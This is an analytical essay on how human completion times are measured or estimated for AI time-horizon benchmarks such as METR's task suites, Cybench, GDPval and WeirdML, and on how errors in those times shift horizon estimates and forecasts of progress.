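The contributor's test would be difficult to repeat for the newest models, because removing the estimated tasks from TH1.1 would leave only five tasks of eight hours or more, too few to determine the top of the curve. A large change in the result might only reflect which five tasks were left.

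### What it would cost to measure instead

METR relies on estimates mainly because long attempts are expensive. Suppose it wanted two attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. That would be:

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

These 3,200 hours are more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind all of TH1. Pay would come to $192,000 at $60 an hour, roughly what baselining for TH1 seems to have cost, and $480,000 at the $150 an hour that METR once paid experienced open-source developers. The total cost would pass a million dollars at a little over $310 an hour, a rate that might have to cover bonuses, recruitment and the review of recordings as well as pay.

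These sums assume that every attempt succeeds, but failed attempts cost money too. If half of attempts failed, and failures took as long as successes, METR would need 6,400 hours to get two successful times per task. At $150 an hour, that is $960,000 before other expenses. If only a quarter of attempts succeeded, it would be almost $2 million.

For that money, METR would replace estimates that are usually within a factor of four with measurements that are usually within a factor of two. The measurements would still have the biases of other baselines, including the bias from leaving out failed attempts.

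Two attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks would cost about $2.5 million at the same rate, even if nobody failed. METR would also have to find skilled people who could leave their other work for a month.

Splitting a long task among several people wouldn't solve the problem, because each new person would first have to learn what the others had done, and the total time would include that repeated learning.

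A co-author of METR's original paper replied to the HCAST contributor that the team had made the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because good tasks are very expensive to create. The co-author wished the team had baselines for all of them, but thought METR would probably move to a different kind of safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before it got them.

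Instead of timing all 50 tasks, METR could choose ten at random and get two successful times for each, which would take 640 hours if nobody failed. Those times would show whether METR's estimates for long tasks are too high or too low on average, though they wouldn't make the other 40 estimates less noisy. Given the spreads METR reports, METR could use ten tasks to measure that average error to within a factor of about 1.6 in 80% of cases.

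The labels for the shortest SWE-bench Verified tasks seem to have shared an error of this kind. The check would work only if METR kept the ten tasks it had drawn and paid people enough to finish them. If it replaced the hardest ones with tasks that people were willing to complete, it would again be checking its estimates on the easier tasks.

### Why METR stopped trusting measurements above 16 hours

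METR doesn't explain on its results page how it derived the 16-hour limit it announced in May 2026, but the contents of TH1.1 make the problem clear.

A 50% horizon is easiest to locate when a model succeeds at most tasks below it and fails at most tasks above it. None of TH1.1's tasks is longer than 30 hours. With β set to 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still have a 35% chance of completing a 30-hour task. Its chance would fall to 20% only for a 64-hour task, which is more than twice as long as any task in the suite. The fitted curve therefore depends heavily on its assumed shape and on how the model does on a few of the longest tasks.

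Most of those tasks have estimated lengths as well. A task estimated at 16 hours may take four hours or 60, so a success on it could show very different levels of ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, so METR was placing models well above eight hours on a scale it had measured mainly below that.

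Problems were visible before the warning. Cotra gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the upper end was far beyond the longest task. The interval accounts only for variation in the choice of tasks and in a model's repeated runs, not for errors in the human times.

The 16-hour limit applies to the measurement, not to the models. A model with a published horizon of 20 hours is very likely better than one with a horizon of two. But the suite can't reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 40, a difference of only a few months at recent rates of progress.

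### Longer tasks in TH2

METR needed longer tasks to get past this limit, and TH2 includes them. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix to the November update on AI capabilities "getting harder to measure".

Adding such tasks fixes one of the two problems with TH1.1. If the best models fail at most of them, the curve has failures above its crossing point, which no longer lies near the edge of the suite. The human times are still only as certain as the estimates behind them. METR's figure of 1.05 comes from the earlier suites, where people could check an estimate by finishing the task in a few hours. There is no reason to expect the same accuracy for a task that would take weeks, and the error could be larger if researchers have never watched anyone do something similar.

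The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgment, Newsroom America reports. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

For tasks like these, the length depends on how good an answer has to be. A researcher might sketch an evaluation in an afternoon but need weeks to produce one that colleagues would use, and could reasonably describe either as designing an evaluation. Estimating the time requires a clear standard for success, which a scoring program provides on most HCAST tasks. On the philosophy task, METR can compare the quality of people's scores directly with that of models' scores, so it can tell that models are worse without knowing how long either took.

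The human time matters again if such a task counts toward a model's time horizon. Failing a task that takes people a month lowers the horizon very little, because the curve already predicts failure. If the same task takes people only 20 minutes, failing it lowers the horizon much more for a model that is supposed to handle a full day's work. An error in the estimate would then matter most for judgment tasks that people finish quickly, which also take the least effort to time.

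## What happens if people are scored by the same rule as the models?

METR can calculate a 50% time horizon for people as it does for a model, by fitting the curve to the successes and failures of all their baseline attempts. Kwa and colleagues got about 1.5 hours, and METR's first account of the result gave about one hour. Both are well below the roughly eight hours one might expect, given that METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task.

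If that figure is right, models have already overtaken people, because o3's horizon of 110 minutes is longer. Kwa and colleagues had noted that, by this figure, the best models would overtake people in less than seven months.

### Why the answer isn't eight hours

If half of all qualified people would finish a task within eight hours, a qualified person who works on it for eight hours has a 50% chance of success. If METR also lists the task at eight hours, that person's 50% horizon is eight hours. By the same reasoning, someone given two hours should have a two-hour horizon.

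If everyone stops after eight hours and half of them have completed the task by then, METR lists the task at about 4.3 hours because it averages only the successful attempts. People's horizon is then about 4.3 hours, the listed length at which they succeed half the time, even if nobody quits early or submits a wrong answer.

Quitting early lowers people's time horizon further. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish in an hour, and two give up after 30 minutes. The task length is one hour and the success rate is 50%. If the same thing happened on other tasks, people would have a one-hour horizon, although nobody had worked longer than an hour.

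*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online essay, gives the details of METR's fitted curve for people. Their 50% horizon is 98 minutes. The slope of their curve, β, is about 0.56 with natural logarithms. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and a β of about 0.84. The two curves give these success rates:

| Task length | Baseliners | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 78% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
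| 4 hours | 38% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

The eight-hour limit can't explain most of the failures on short tasks. If a task takes a typical person an hour and times vary as much as METR estimates, more than 99% of people would finish it within eight hours, but the fitted curve puts their success rate at only 57%.

### METR's reply

Kwa and colleagues call the human horizon artificially low and warn that it isn't directly comparable to a model's. They blame the pay scheme and mismatched expertise, which are also their reasons for leaving failures out of the averages. In the recordings, people also sometimes gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

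The failure rate on hour-long tasks supports this reply, since so few of those failures can be due to the time limit. But it doesn't show that all the failures should be ignored. Some people presumably submitted wrong answers, as models do. Rein also said on AXRP that when someone with reasonable expertise fails, that is evidence the task is hard.

The curve also doesn't describe any one person, because it combines many people who each tried a few tasks. If a security specialist fails a machine learning task and a machine learning engineer fails a security task, both failures lower the curve, even if each person could have done the other's task. People who were well matched to their tasks and well paid to finish them would almost certainly have a horizon longer than 1.5 hours, but the existing data can't show how much longer.

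### The case for comparing models with people anyway

The essay's author accepts that the human data are weak but thinks they are still a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed 50%. People's success rates also fall as tasks get longer, so it is odd to ask a model to reach 50% on a task that most people fail. Extending the human curve to a task of one month gives a success rate of about 3%. (That is for a month of 720 hours. METR's working month of 167 hours gives about 7%.)

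People might not reliably complete a month-long task that continued the trend in METR's existing tasks. Those tasks get harder in several ways as they get longer, and nobody knows what a month-long one would be like. Professionals regularly complete projects that take months, but the author argues that it matters what makes a project long. A project made up of many routine steps is different from a proof of a difficult theorem, even if both take a month.

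This is a good argument against treating any particular 50% horizon as "human level", but a weaker one against using 50% to track progress. Tracking progress only requires METR to apply the same standard to every model, whether or not people would meet it. Replacing 50% with the human success rate would make the standard depend partly on the pay scheme.

### The crossing point

One proposed measure is the longest task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's baseliners, which is where their success curves cross. GPT-5 does better than the baseliners on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at 269 minutes (about 4.5 hours), where both succeed about 36% of the time.

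The crossing point follows from the two fitted curves. Let h and β be the model's horizon and slope, and H and B the baseliners'. The success rates are equal when the expressions inside the two logistic functions are equal:

β(log h − log t) = B(log H − log t)

Collecting the terms with t on one side gives:

(β − B) log t = β log h − B log H

The right-hand side is the same as (β − B) log h + B(log h − log H). Dividing by β − B and converting back from logarithms gives the crossing point:

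t = h × (h/H)^(B/(β − B))

For GPT-5, the exponent is 0.56 / (0.84 − 0.56), or 2. GPT-5's horizon is 1.4 times the baseliners', so the crossing point is about 137 × 1.4² minutes, which is close to the published 269 minutes.

In this analysis, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. By simple extrapolation, the crossing point would reach one month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon would reach one month in November 2030.

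Most of the difference between the two doubling times comes from the formula. Doubling the horizon h doubles both the first factor and the ratio h/H, which the formula then raises to a power. With GPT-5's exponent of 2, the crossing point becomes 2 × 2², or eight times as long. Each doubling of the horizon therefore doubles the crossing point three times, which would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to about 2.3 even if the models' underlying progress were exactly the same.

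### Why the crossing point explodes

The exponent has β − B in its denominator, so it becomes very large when the two slopes are nearly equal. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, almost three times the baseliners' 98. If we keep those two horizons fixed and change only the model's slope, the crossing point changes like this:

| How much steeper the model's slope is | Crossing point |
|---|---|
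| 50% | 42 hours |
| 20% | 45 days |
| 10% | 27 years |
| 5% | 1.4 million years |
| Equal slopes | The curves never cross |

Opus 4.5's fitted slope was about 5% steeper than the baseliners'. The author calculated that the two curves cross at 444 billion minutes, which is more than 800,000 years. The slopes as rounded in the essay, 0.40 and 0.38 on a base-2 scale, give about 240 billion minutes, so rounding alone nearly halves the answer. At 444 billion minutes, the predicted success rate on both curves is about four in a million.

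The author warns against taking this number literally and tries a stronger human baseline, in which people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22% and their success rate on one-minute tasks is unchanged. This flattens the human curve and raises the human horizon to 16 hours. Opus 4.5's crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes.

The stronger baseline also changes which model looks better, even though the models' own results stay the same. With METR's actual human data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a crossing point of 440 minutes, far below Opus 4.5's. With the stronger baseline, its crossing point is 39.4 minutes, slightly above Opus 4.5's.

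The models' slopes are uncertain too. METR's original fitting method made every model's curve slightly too shallow, which METR corrected in March 2026. Failures on easy tasks also flatten a curve. To show this, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. Those figures imply its β rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

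With the same human curve, the altered results would lower Opus 4.6's crossing point from more than a trillion minutes to about 6,000 minutes (a hundred hours). This would make the model look far worse, even though the altered results are strictly better than the real ones. The 50% horizon would also fall, but only by a quarter.

### Are models' slopes catching up with people's?

The author argues that models' slopes have been flattening over time. If a model's slope reached the human slope, the crossing point would be infinite, so the author fits a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. That date is September 2026 with METR's human data, December 2026 if people would succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and April 2027 if they would succeed on 80%. The choice of human success rates moves the forecast by only seven months, though it changes the crossing point for a single model enormously.

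However, the forecast depends on the trend in slopes, which the author describes as noisy, with an R² of about 0.3. In its March analysis, METR also tested different curves on tasks left out of the fitting, and a version with one slope for all models made the best predictions. Much of the apparent difference between models' slopes may therefore be noise.

If all models share one slope, they also share the exponent in the crossing formula. The crossing point then depends only on the 50% horizon, so it adds no information about which model is better. It would still grow faster than the 50% horizon, but it wouldn't reach infinity at any finite date.

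Long crossing points also depend on both curves keeping their shape far beyond METR's longest task, which takes 30 hours. Fithian found that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI already bends within the range METR has tested, so there is little reason to trust the curves for tasks that take months, let alone centuries.

### What the human success rates can support

METR's data support a limited comparison. According to the fitted curves, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, and Opus 4.5 was more reliable at every task length in the suite. On 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's curve gives a success rate of about 33%, compared with 22% for the contractors.

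These contractors often had a financial reason to give up on a hard task, so the comparison doesn't show that either model is more reliable than an engineer who is paid to finish. When a reader questioned the result for Opus 4.5, the essay's author replied that the model had caught up with METR's existing baselines, not with properly motivated engineers. To compare models with such engineers, METR would need to pay people to persist and match them more closely to their tasks.

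The data also show that skilled people fail some of the tasks METR gives them. METR's contractors succeeded less than half the time on four-hour tasks, which is worse than a model that succeeds half the time, even though such a model may look unreliable.

### A two-hour horizon and two hours of work

A model's two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not the model's running time, so it differs from a person's ability to work for two hours. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human labor a model can replace with a 50% success rate.

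The second is about how long a person is available, which doesn't determine what they can finish. METR's baseliners could work for eight hours, but their measured horizon was 1.5 hours. Outside a benchmark, people also take on work much longer than a single session, because they can come back to it the next day, ask a colleague for help or change the plan with their manager.

METR says in its note that its suite has no tasks involving repeated exchanges with a person. The suite therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon would match someone who works on a project for three years with regular feedback, or would have to do the whole project alone.

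## How do other evaluators obtain human times?

Few other evaluators pay people to do every task while being timed. Most take times from contests or existing benchmarks, ask experts how long a task takes, or have language models guess. These methods all give times in hours, but a two-hour task in one benchmark can involve far more work than a two-hour task in another.

### Borrowing times from other benchmarks

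METR reused other organizations' human times in July 2025, when it compared time horizons across fields. For OSWorld, it divided the times by people's 72% success rate to correct for failed attempts.

Dividing by the success rate makes task length closer to the total human work per success than to the typical time of the people who succeeded. If attempts take ten minutes whether or not they succeed, 100 attempts take 1,000 minutes and produce 72 successes, or 13.9 minutes per success. The same correction would make HCAST times 61% longer if 62% of attempts succeeded, so an hour on OSWorld and an hour on HCAST aren't quite equivalent.

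In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) object that such conversions need special rules for each benchmark and strong assumptions about its tasks. They expect these rules and assumptions to become less reliable as benchmarks grow more varied and open-ended.

### Contest records

Many human completion times are available for cybersecurity tasks because people compete in Capture the Flag (CTF) contests. In each challenge, a team finds a secret string, the flag, by breaking into a system or decoding a file.

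*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. It uses first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve a challenge. These times range from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted the results of 2024's models well. Most attempts at challenges with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less succeeded, and no model solved a challenge with a longer time without hints.

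Failures don't distort a first-solve time, because the fastest team is the same whether or not the slower ones finish. But the fastest team is rarely typical. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) asked human teams how they had matched the speed of AI agents in another contest, and the teams credited their long experience as professional CTF players who knew the standard techniques. The fastest team may also have split the work among several people. However, a team may finish other challenges before starting a hard one, which lengthens its time if the clock starts when the organizers release the challenge.

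Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research used a different time for Cyber Apocalypse 2025, a contest open to people and AI agents with more than 8,000 human teams. The contest's host, Hack The Box, measures the median time participants take from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Like METR's averages, this median is too short because it excludes people who never finish. But the contest ran for several days, so the measured time would also include sleep or hours spent on other challenges.

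Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI could solve challenges that take a median participant about an hour, though the caption of their graph refers to the top 1% of human teams. They found horizons of a similar order of magnitude whichever share of top teams they counted as experts. The leaderboard is a questionable way to choose those experts because it ranks teams by how many challenges they solved, and by speed when teams are tied. Some teams will rank highly partly because they were lucky on the same challenges that the researchers use to time them.

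### Times that experts report

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary professional work, such as legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work and reported how long each task takes in the real world. Several reviewers from the same occupation checked the times and corrected errors, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the experts may still have reported times that were too long or too short.

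These times come from people who know the job well, unlike the workers METR tries to represent, who have little context. There are no failed attempts to exclude, because each author is describing work they can do. But nobody observed the work, and an expert might forget interruptions, leave out preparation or report how long the task should take instead of how long it took.

Published figures also differ for the 220 tasks that OpenAI released. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 6.7 hours (404 minutes) in their cost analysis, but a table of task statistics gives an average of 9.49 hours and a median of five. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which measures the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, reports a median of only 2.34 hours for GDPval. It mentions annotations added by the data company Snorkel AI, so the lower figure may come from different experts.

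Differences of this size affect what GDPval implies about saving labor. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries GPT-5 once, reviews the result and does the task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is:

M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's running time, R the review time, w the probability that the model's work is good enough, and H the human completion time. OpenAI measured R with monitoring software and found an average of 109 minutes. M is about 4.5 minutes, w is 39%, and H is 404 minutes. The expected time is therefore 360 minutes, so the expert works 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

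If the experts had reported twice the true time, H would be 202 minutes and the expected time with GPT-5 would be 237 minutes, so using GPT-5 would slow the expert down. GPT-5 saves time only when the human time is above about 291 minutes. The published average is well above this, but the saving would disappear if the true times were 30% lower than the self-reports.

### One task, several human times

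The fastest team's time, the median time among solvers and a self-reported time would differ even if everyone measured or remembered their time perfectly. Suppose a typical contestant needs four hours for a task, and contestants' times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners. A hundred contestants try it alone, and everyone who hasn't finished after four hours gives up. An expert who regularly does this kind of work needs three hours and reports that time.

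| Method | Human time |
|---|---|
| Fastest of the 100 | 35 min |
| Geometric mean of the successful times | 2 h 10 min |
| Median among solvers | 2 h 22 min |
| The expert's own report | 3 h |
| Median for everyone, if they all continued | 4 h |

If a model succeeded half the time on tasks like this one, its horizon could be anywhere from 35 minutes to four hours, depending on the method.

The fastest time would typically be 75 minutes with ten contestants and 20 minutes with a thousand, although on a real task it would eventually stop falling because people need time to read the instructions. This makes first-solve times from different contests hard to compare.

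Differences in the number of entrants could also distort the trend in horizons. If a thousand teams try an easy challenge but only ten try a hard one, the easy challenge's time shrinks much more, and the ratio of the hard challenge's time to the easy one's comes out almost four times too large. This would make progress look too fast. The error would be smaller if the ten teams were unusually good.

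The median among solvers depends on the time limit instead, and would be lower if the contestants had stopped after two hours.

### Timing cybersecurity professionals

Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used first-solve times as the main reference point for estimating how long other CTF challenges take. After a reader pointed out that these are the fastest times in a group, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the cybersecurity horizons were so much shorter than METR's software horizons.

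The best models in that analysis had a 50% horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, lists other weaknesses: AI helped produce many of the human times, models had only one try at each task, and all the longer tasks were CTF challenges.

Peters then set up a nonprofit, Lyptus Research, to time professionals. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. Ten professionals took part. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had time horizons of about three hours, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

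Three hours is 30 times the earlier figure, but Opus 4.6 came out only about seven months after Peters published the first analysis. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, seven months of progress would multiply the horizon by 2.3. Most of the remaining factor of 13 probably comes from changes in method, including the human times, the choice of tasks and how the models were run. The two results don't show how much each change contributed.

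In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it timed experts on just over a third of the tasks it uses for its cybersecurity horizons and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for those. METR also has few human times for its longest tasks.

AISI also uses human hours to measure partial progress. It estimates that an expert would need 14 hours to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The best run in one set of tests completed 22 steps (69%), but AISI estimated that these would take an expert only about six hours (about 43% of the total). The percentage of hours is more informative if the estimates for each step are good, but errors in them distort the score.

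### Recording office work

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) recorded people doing long tasks in office software without help from a language model. Its developers interviewed and tested 20 annotators, who were meant to represent junior workers. At least two people did each task, and a third did it if the first two times differed substantially.

The human time is the ordinary average of the two shortest valid times. For valid times of one, two and eight hours, this gives 1.5 hours, whereas METR's geometric mean gives about 2.5. The third person's time can lower the result but never raise it, so the method tends to shorten the times for tasks on which people differ most. It does protect the results from someone who takes a long break, and long breaks may be a bigger risk in office work than unusually fast attempts.

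File histories are a cheaper source of human times. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents on finding information and presenting it in documents, took its human times from Google Drive's edit logs. The logs record activity about every three minutes. They may miss reading done before the first edit, and it is hard to tell from them whether someone was thinking or taking a break. The researchers estimated an average of three hours per task. They didn't run a controlled human baseline, which they calculated would cost $4,950 for one attempt at each of 110 tasks at $15 an hour.

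### Asking language models to estimate human times

*WeirdML time horizons* uses language models' estimates of human times because timing people was too expensive. Four models predicted how long a median AI researcher would take, without AI help, to reach each of five scores on every task in WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning tasks. The prompts described the task, the researcher and the available tools, and included code that AI models had written to reach various scores.

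The predictions sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Before looking at them, the author made estimates for three tasks. These estimates were about a third of the models' predictions for the lowest score and an eighth for the highest. The author thinks the models' predictions don't account for how resourceful people can be when they have weeks to work on a problem. For example, a person could label the data by hand or work out how someone had generated it.

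With human times predicted by four language models, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. The 95% confidence interval is 21.6 to 62.4 hours, but it accounts only for the choice of tasks. If all four models overestimate human times, the true horizon could easily be below 21.6 hours.

Adjusting the predictions to match the author's estimates made the horizons three to eight times shorter, but the doubling time rose only from 4.8 to 5.7 months. Shortening every time by the same factor would have left the doubling time unchanged, but the adjustment shortened the times for high scores most, and newer models reach high scores more often.

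Liu and colleagues tested two of the same language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on Cybench. Both consistently predicted longer times than the contest records. But Liu and colleagues asked the models how long an expert would take, and the records show the fastest team's time, so even a perfect prediction would usually have been longer than the record. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models' estimates covered too narrow a range and didn't separate the longer tasks well. On WeirdML, their estimates seem to cover too wide a range, so no single correction would work for both benchmarks.

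### Inferring human times from AI results

BRIDGE, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, uses the successes and failures of AI models instead of asking them for estimates. It models the probability that a model succeeds at a task as:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Liu and colleagues estimated all three from results on several benchmarks. They then used METR's tasks to convert difficulty into human time, h:

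log h = slope × b + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and the line fitted METR's times with an R² of 0.81. Liu and colleagues could then predict a human time for any task that enough models had tried. They calculated a doubling time of about six months, close to METR's. METR's human times determine the slope of the fitted line, so this result isn't fully independent support for METR's trend.

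On Cybench, 92.3% of BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two of the first-solve time. Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence of accuracy, but METR's times are for typical successful contractors, while Cybench's are for the fastest contest team. If BRIDGE predicted contractors' times correctly, its predictions should usually be longer than the first-solve times. The close match suggests that some other difference between the benchmarks offsets this gap. Liu and colleagues also left out challenges that no model had solved, so the test doesn't cover the hardest ones.

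BRIDGE assigns a long human time to any task that is hard for models, even if people do it quickly. It would predict a long time for the commenting job in METR's internal experiment, which took a maintainer less than five minutes but which every model failed. Its predictions are useful for putting benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty for AI, but they can't show where difficulty differs between people and models.

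### What reporting standards ask for

Wei and colleagues' call for more rigorous human baselines applies to all these methods. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, evaluators should state the number of human participants, how they recruited them and how the humans' test differed from the AI's. *BetterBench* (2024) scores the quality of benchmarks. A benchmark gets full marks on the human performance criterion if its developers state that performance and explain how they obtained it.

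A benchmark can get full marks from *BetterBench* with either self-reports or timed attempts, so good documentation doesn't make two human times comparable. This table compares the methods as measures of how long a typical qualified person would take:

| Source | Whose time | Failed attempts | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's measured times | A few contractors per task | Left out | Too short when many people fail |
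| Cybench | The fastest contest team | No effect | Too short, unless the team started late |
| Cyber Apocalypse | The median solver | Left out | Too short because of failures, too long because of breaks |
| GDPval | The expert who wrote the task | None | Unknown |
| *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* | The two fastest valid attempts | Depends on what counts as valid | Too short when people differ |
| WeirdML | Nobody | None | Probably too long |

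The number of participants in a contest can be misleading, because a first-solve time comes from only one team even if thousands entered. Evaluators who estimate time horizons should report how many people attempted each task and how many finished, especially for the longest tasks.

Equal conditions are easier to arrange when people and agents take the same test. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent found nine valid weaknesses and did better than nine of the ten people. This comparison didn't require a human completion time, but it doesn't provide a common scale for comparing the agent with models tested elsewhere.

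A shared contest doesn't guarantee equal conditions either. Palisade's own agents did poorly in Cyber Apocalypse because the software running them couldn't interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

Evaluators can also exclude data in less obvious ways than dropping failed attempts. GDPval's reviewers corrected some self-reported times, so readers need to know how many they changed and by how much. Readers also need to know how many attempts *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* rejected as invalid, and why.

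### Making human times comparable

The most useful step would be for evaluators to publish every attempt, with an anonymous code for the person, the working time, the result and the reason for stopping. Other researchers could then calculate a fastest time, a median or a geometric mean from the same data, and treat failures consistently. Evaluators should also state whether the recorded time includes breaks and reading, and mark which times are estimates.

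Evaluators could correct for differences between their baseliners by each timing their own on some of the same tasks. Published attempts alone wouldn't correct for these differences. If two organizations each collected two successful times on each of 20 shared tasks, and times varied as much as METR finds, they could measure the average ratio between their times to within about 25% in 80% of cases. They could then use that ratio to convert one organization's hours into the other's, if it was similar for short and long tasks.

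Cybench would be a good place to start because its first-solve times are already public. Timing professionals individually on some of its challenges would show how much longer they take than the fastest teams. Contest organizers could make a similar comparison without hiring anyone by publishing the fastest and median times for each challenge, along with how many people tried it and gave up.

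## How far do these choices move the time horizons and their trend?

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor moves all the horizons by that factor and shifts a forecast by months. If the error is larger on long tasks than on short ones, it changes the measured speed of progress, and forecasts based on that speed can be wrong by years. Many problems with baselining vary with task length.

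### Constant errors and growing errors

Kwa and colleagues calculate that if horizons double every 218 days, a twofold error in every human time moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only 0.6 years, because a factor of two is a single doubling. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would move by 4.8 years. That shift implies about eight remaining doublings, roughly the number needed to get from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours. A tenfold error in every human time would move the date by 3.3 doublings, or two years.

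If METR underestimates long tasks more than short ones, the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. Suppose a task listed at 10 minutes really takes 10 minutes, but one listed at 10 hours really takes 20 hours. When the time horizon grows from the first task's length to the second's, METR would measure a 60-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings, but the true increase would be 120-fold, or 6.9 doublings. Both cover the same calendar time, so the true doubling time would be 5.9/6.9 of the measured one, or about 14% shorter. A measured doubling time of 207 days would really be 177 days. Over eight doublings, the difference comes to about eight months.

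The same calculation works for any error that grows steadily on a logarithmic scale:

T = c × t^γ

Here t is the listed length, T is the true length, and c and γ describe the error. A model with a measured horizon of h has a true horizon of c × h^γ, and the true doubling time is the measured one divided by γ. If the listed lengths are all off by the same factor, γ is 1 and the doubling time stays the same whatever c is. In the example above, γ is 6.9/5.9, or about 1.17.

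METR can't detect an error of this form from the agents' results and would need better human times to find it. If H is the true horizon, the ratio t/h in the logistic formula equals (T/H)^(1/γ). Replacing t/h with T/H and β with β/γ therefore gives a curve that fits every success and failure exactly as well.

### Why recent progress is easier to misjudge

An error that grows with task length affects the doubling time less when the trend covers a wider range of task lengths. In its January note, METR says that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in human time, or 13.3 doublings. A twofold error accumulated over that range would make the true doubling time 7% shorter or about 8% longer than the measured one, depending on the error's direction. The note concludes that even errors related to task length wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much.

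The same note includes a warning from Tom Cunningham, also of METR. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR's estimates for them are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could substantially change the measured trend. The published horizon was 39 minutes for o1 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released just under a year later. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every four months. If the estimated lengths of the long tasks were twice the true values, Opus 4.5's true horizon would be about 145 minutes. Horizons would then have doubled only 1.9 times, or once every six months, and the apparent acceleration would almost disappear. If the estimates were half the true values, horizons would have doubled every three months.

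SWE-bench Verified probably has such an error. Its time labels seem far too short only for the quickest tasks, which may be why horizons grew ten times as much on it as on METR's suite between Claude 3 Opus and o1.

### What METR's first paper tested

Kwa and colleagues' results changed little in two of their checks, one using the fastest or slowest time for each task and the other using only the most trusted baseliners.

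The first check is a fairly weak test of the trend. Short tasks tend to have more successes, so using the fastest times shortens them more than long tasks. But the relative error between a task with four successes and one with two is only about 1.4-fold, or half a doubling. The time horizon grew by nearly 12 doublings from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, so the check would change the doubling time by only about 4%.

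In a third test, Kwa and colleagues added random errors by multiplying every task length by a random factor drawn from the spread of real baseline times. They did this 10,000 times, each time recalculating the trend and recording when it would reach a one-month horizon. They ran similar simulations in which they resampled the tasks, the agents' runs or the models, or varied the curve-fitting settings. Combining the sources of uncertainty gave a central forecast of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. METR's January note describes the effect of the baseline noise as minimal.

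The simulation gives each task its own independent error, so some times become too long and others too short, and the errors mostly cancel in the trend. It doesn't test what happens if the times for all the long tasks are wrong in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that systematic biases could affect their forecasts more than the errors they simulated.

The paper also gives a reason to trust the slope more than any single horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in difficulty for models. A suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise every model's horizon. Much of the error is therefore common to all the models and cancels out when they are compared.

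### Capping the longest tasks

By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, close to the upper end of the suite's task lengths, and noise in the long tasks had become a more serious problem. METR first tried to fix this by treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task.

This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on older ones. Some reduction was inevitable because shortening tasks shortens the horizons that METR calculates from them. METR was somewhat reassured that a few models still had horizons above eight hours, since a handful of wildly overestimated tasks couldn't explain that.

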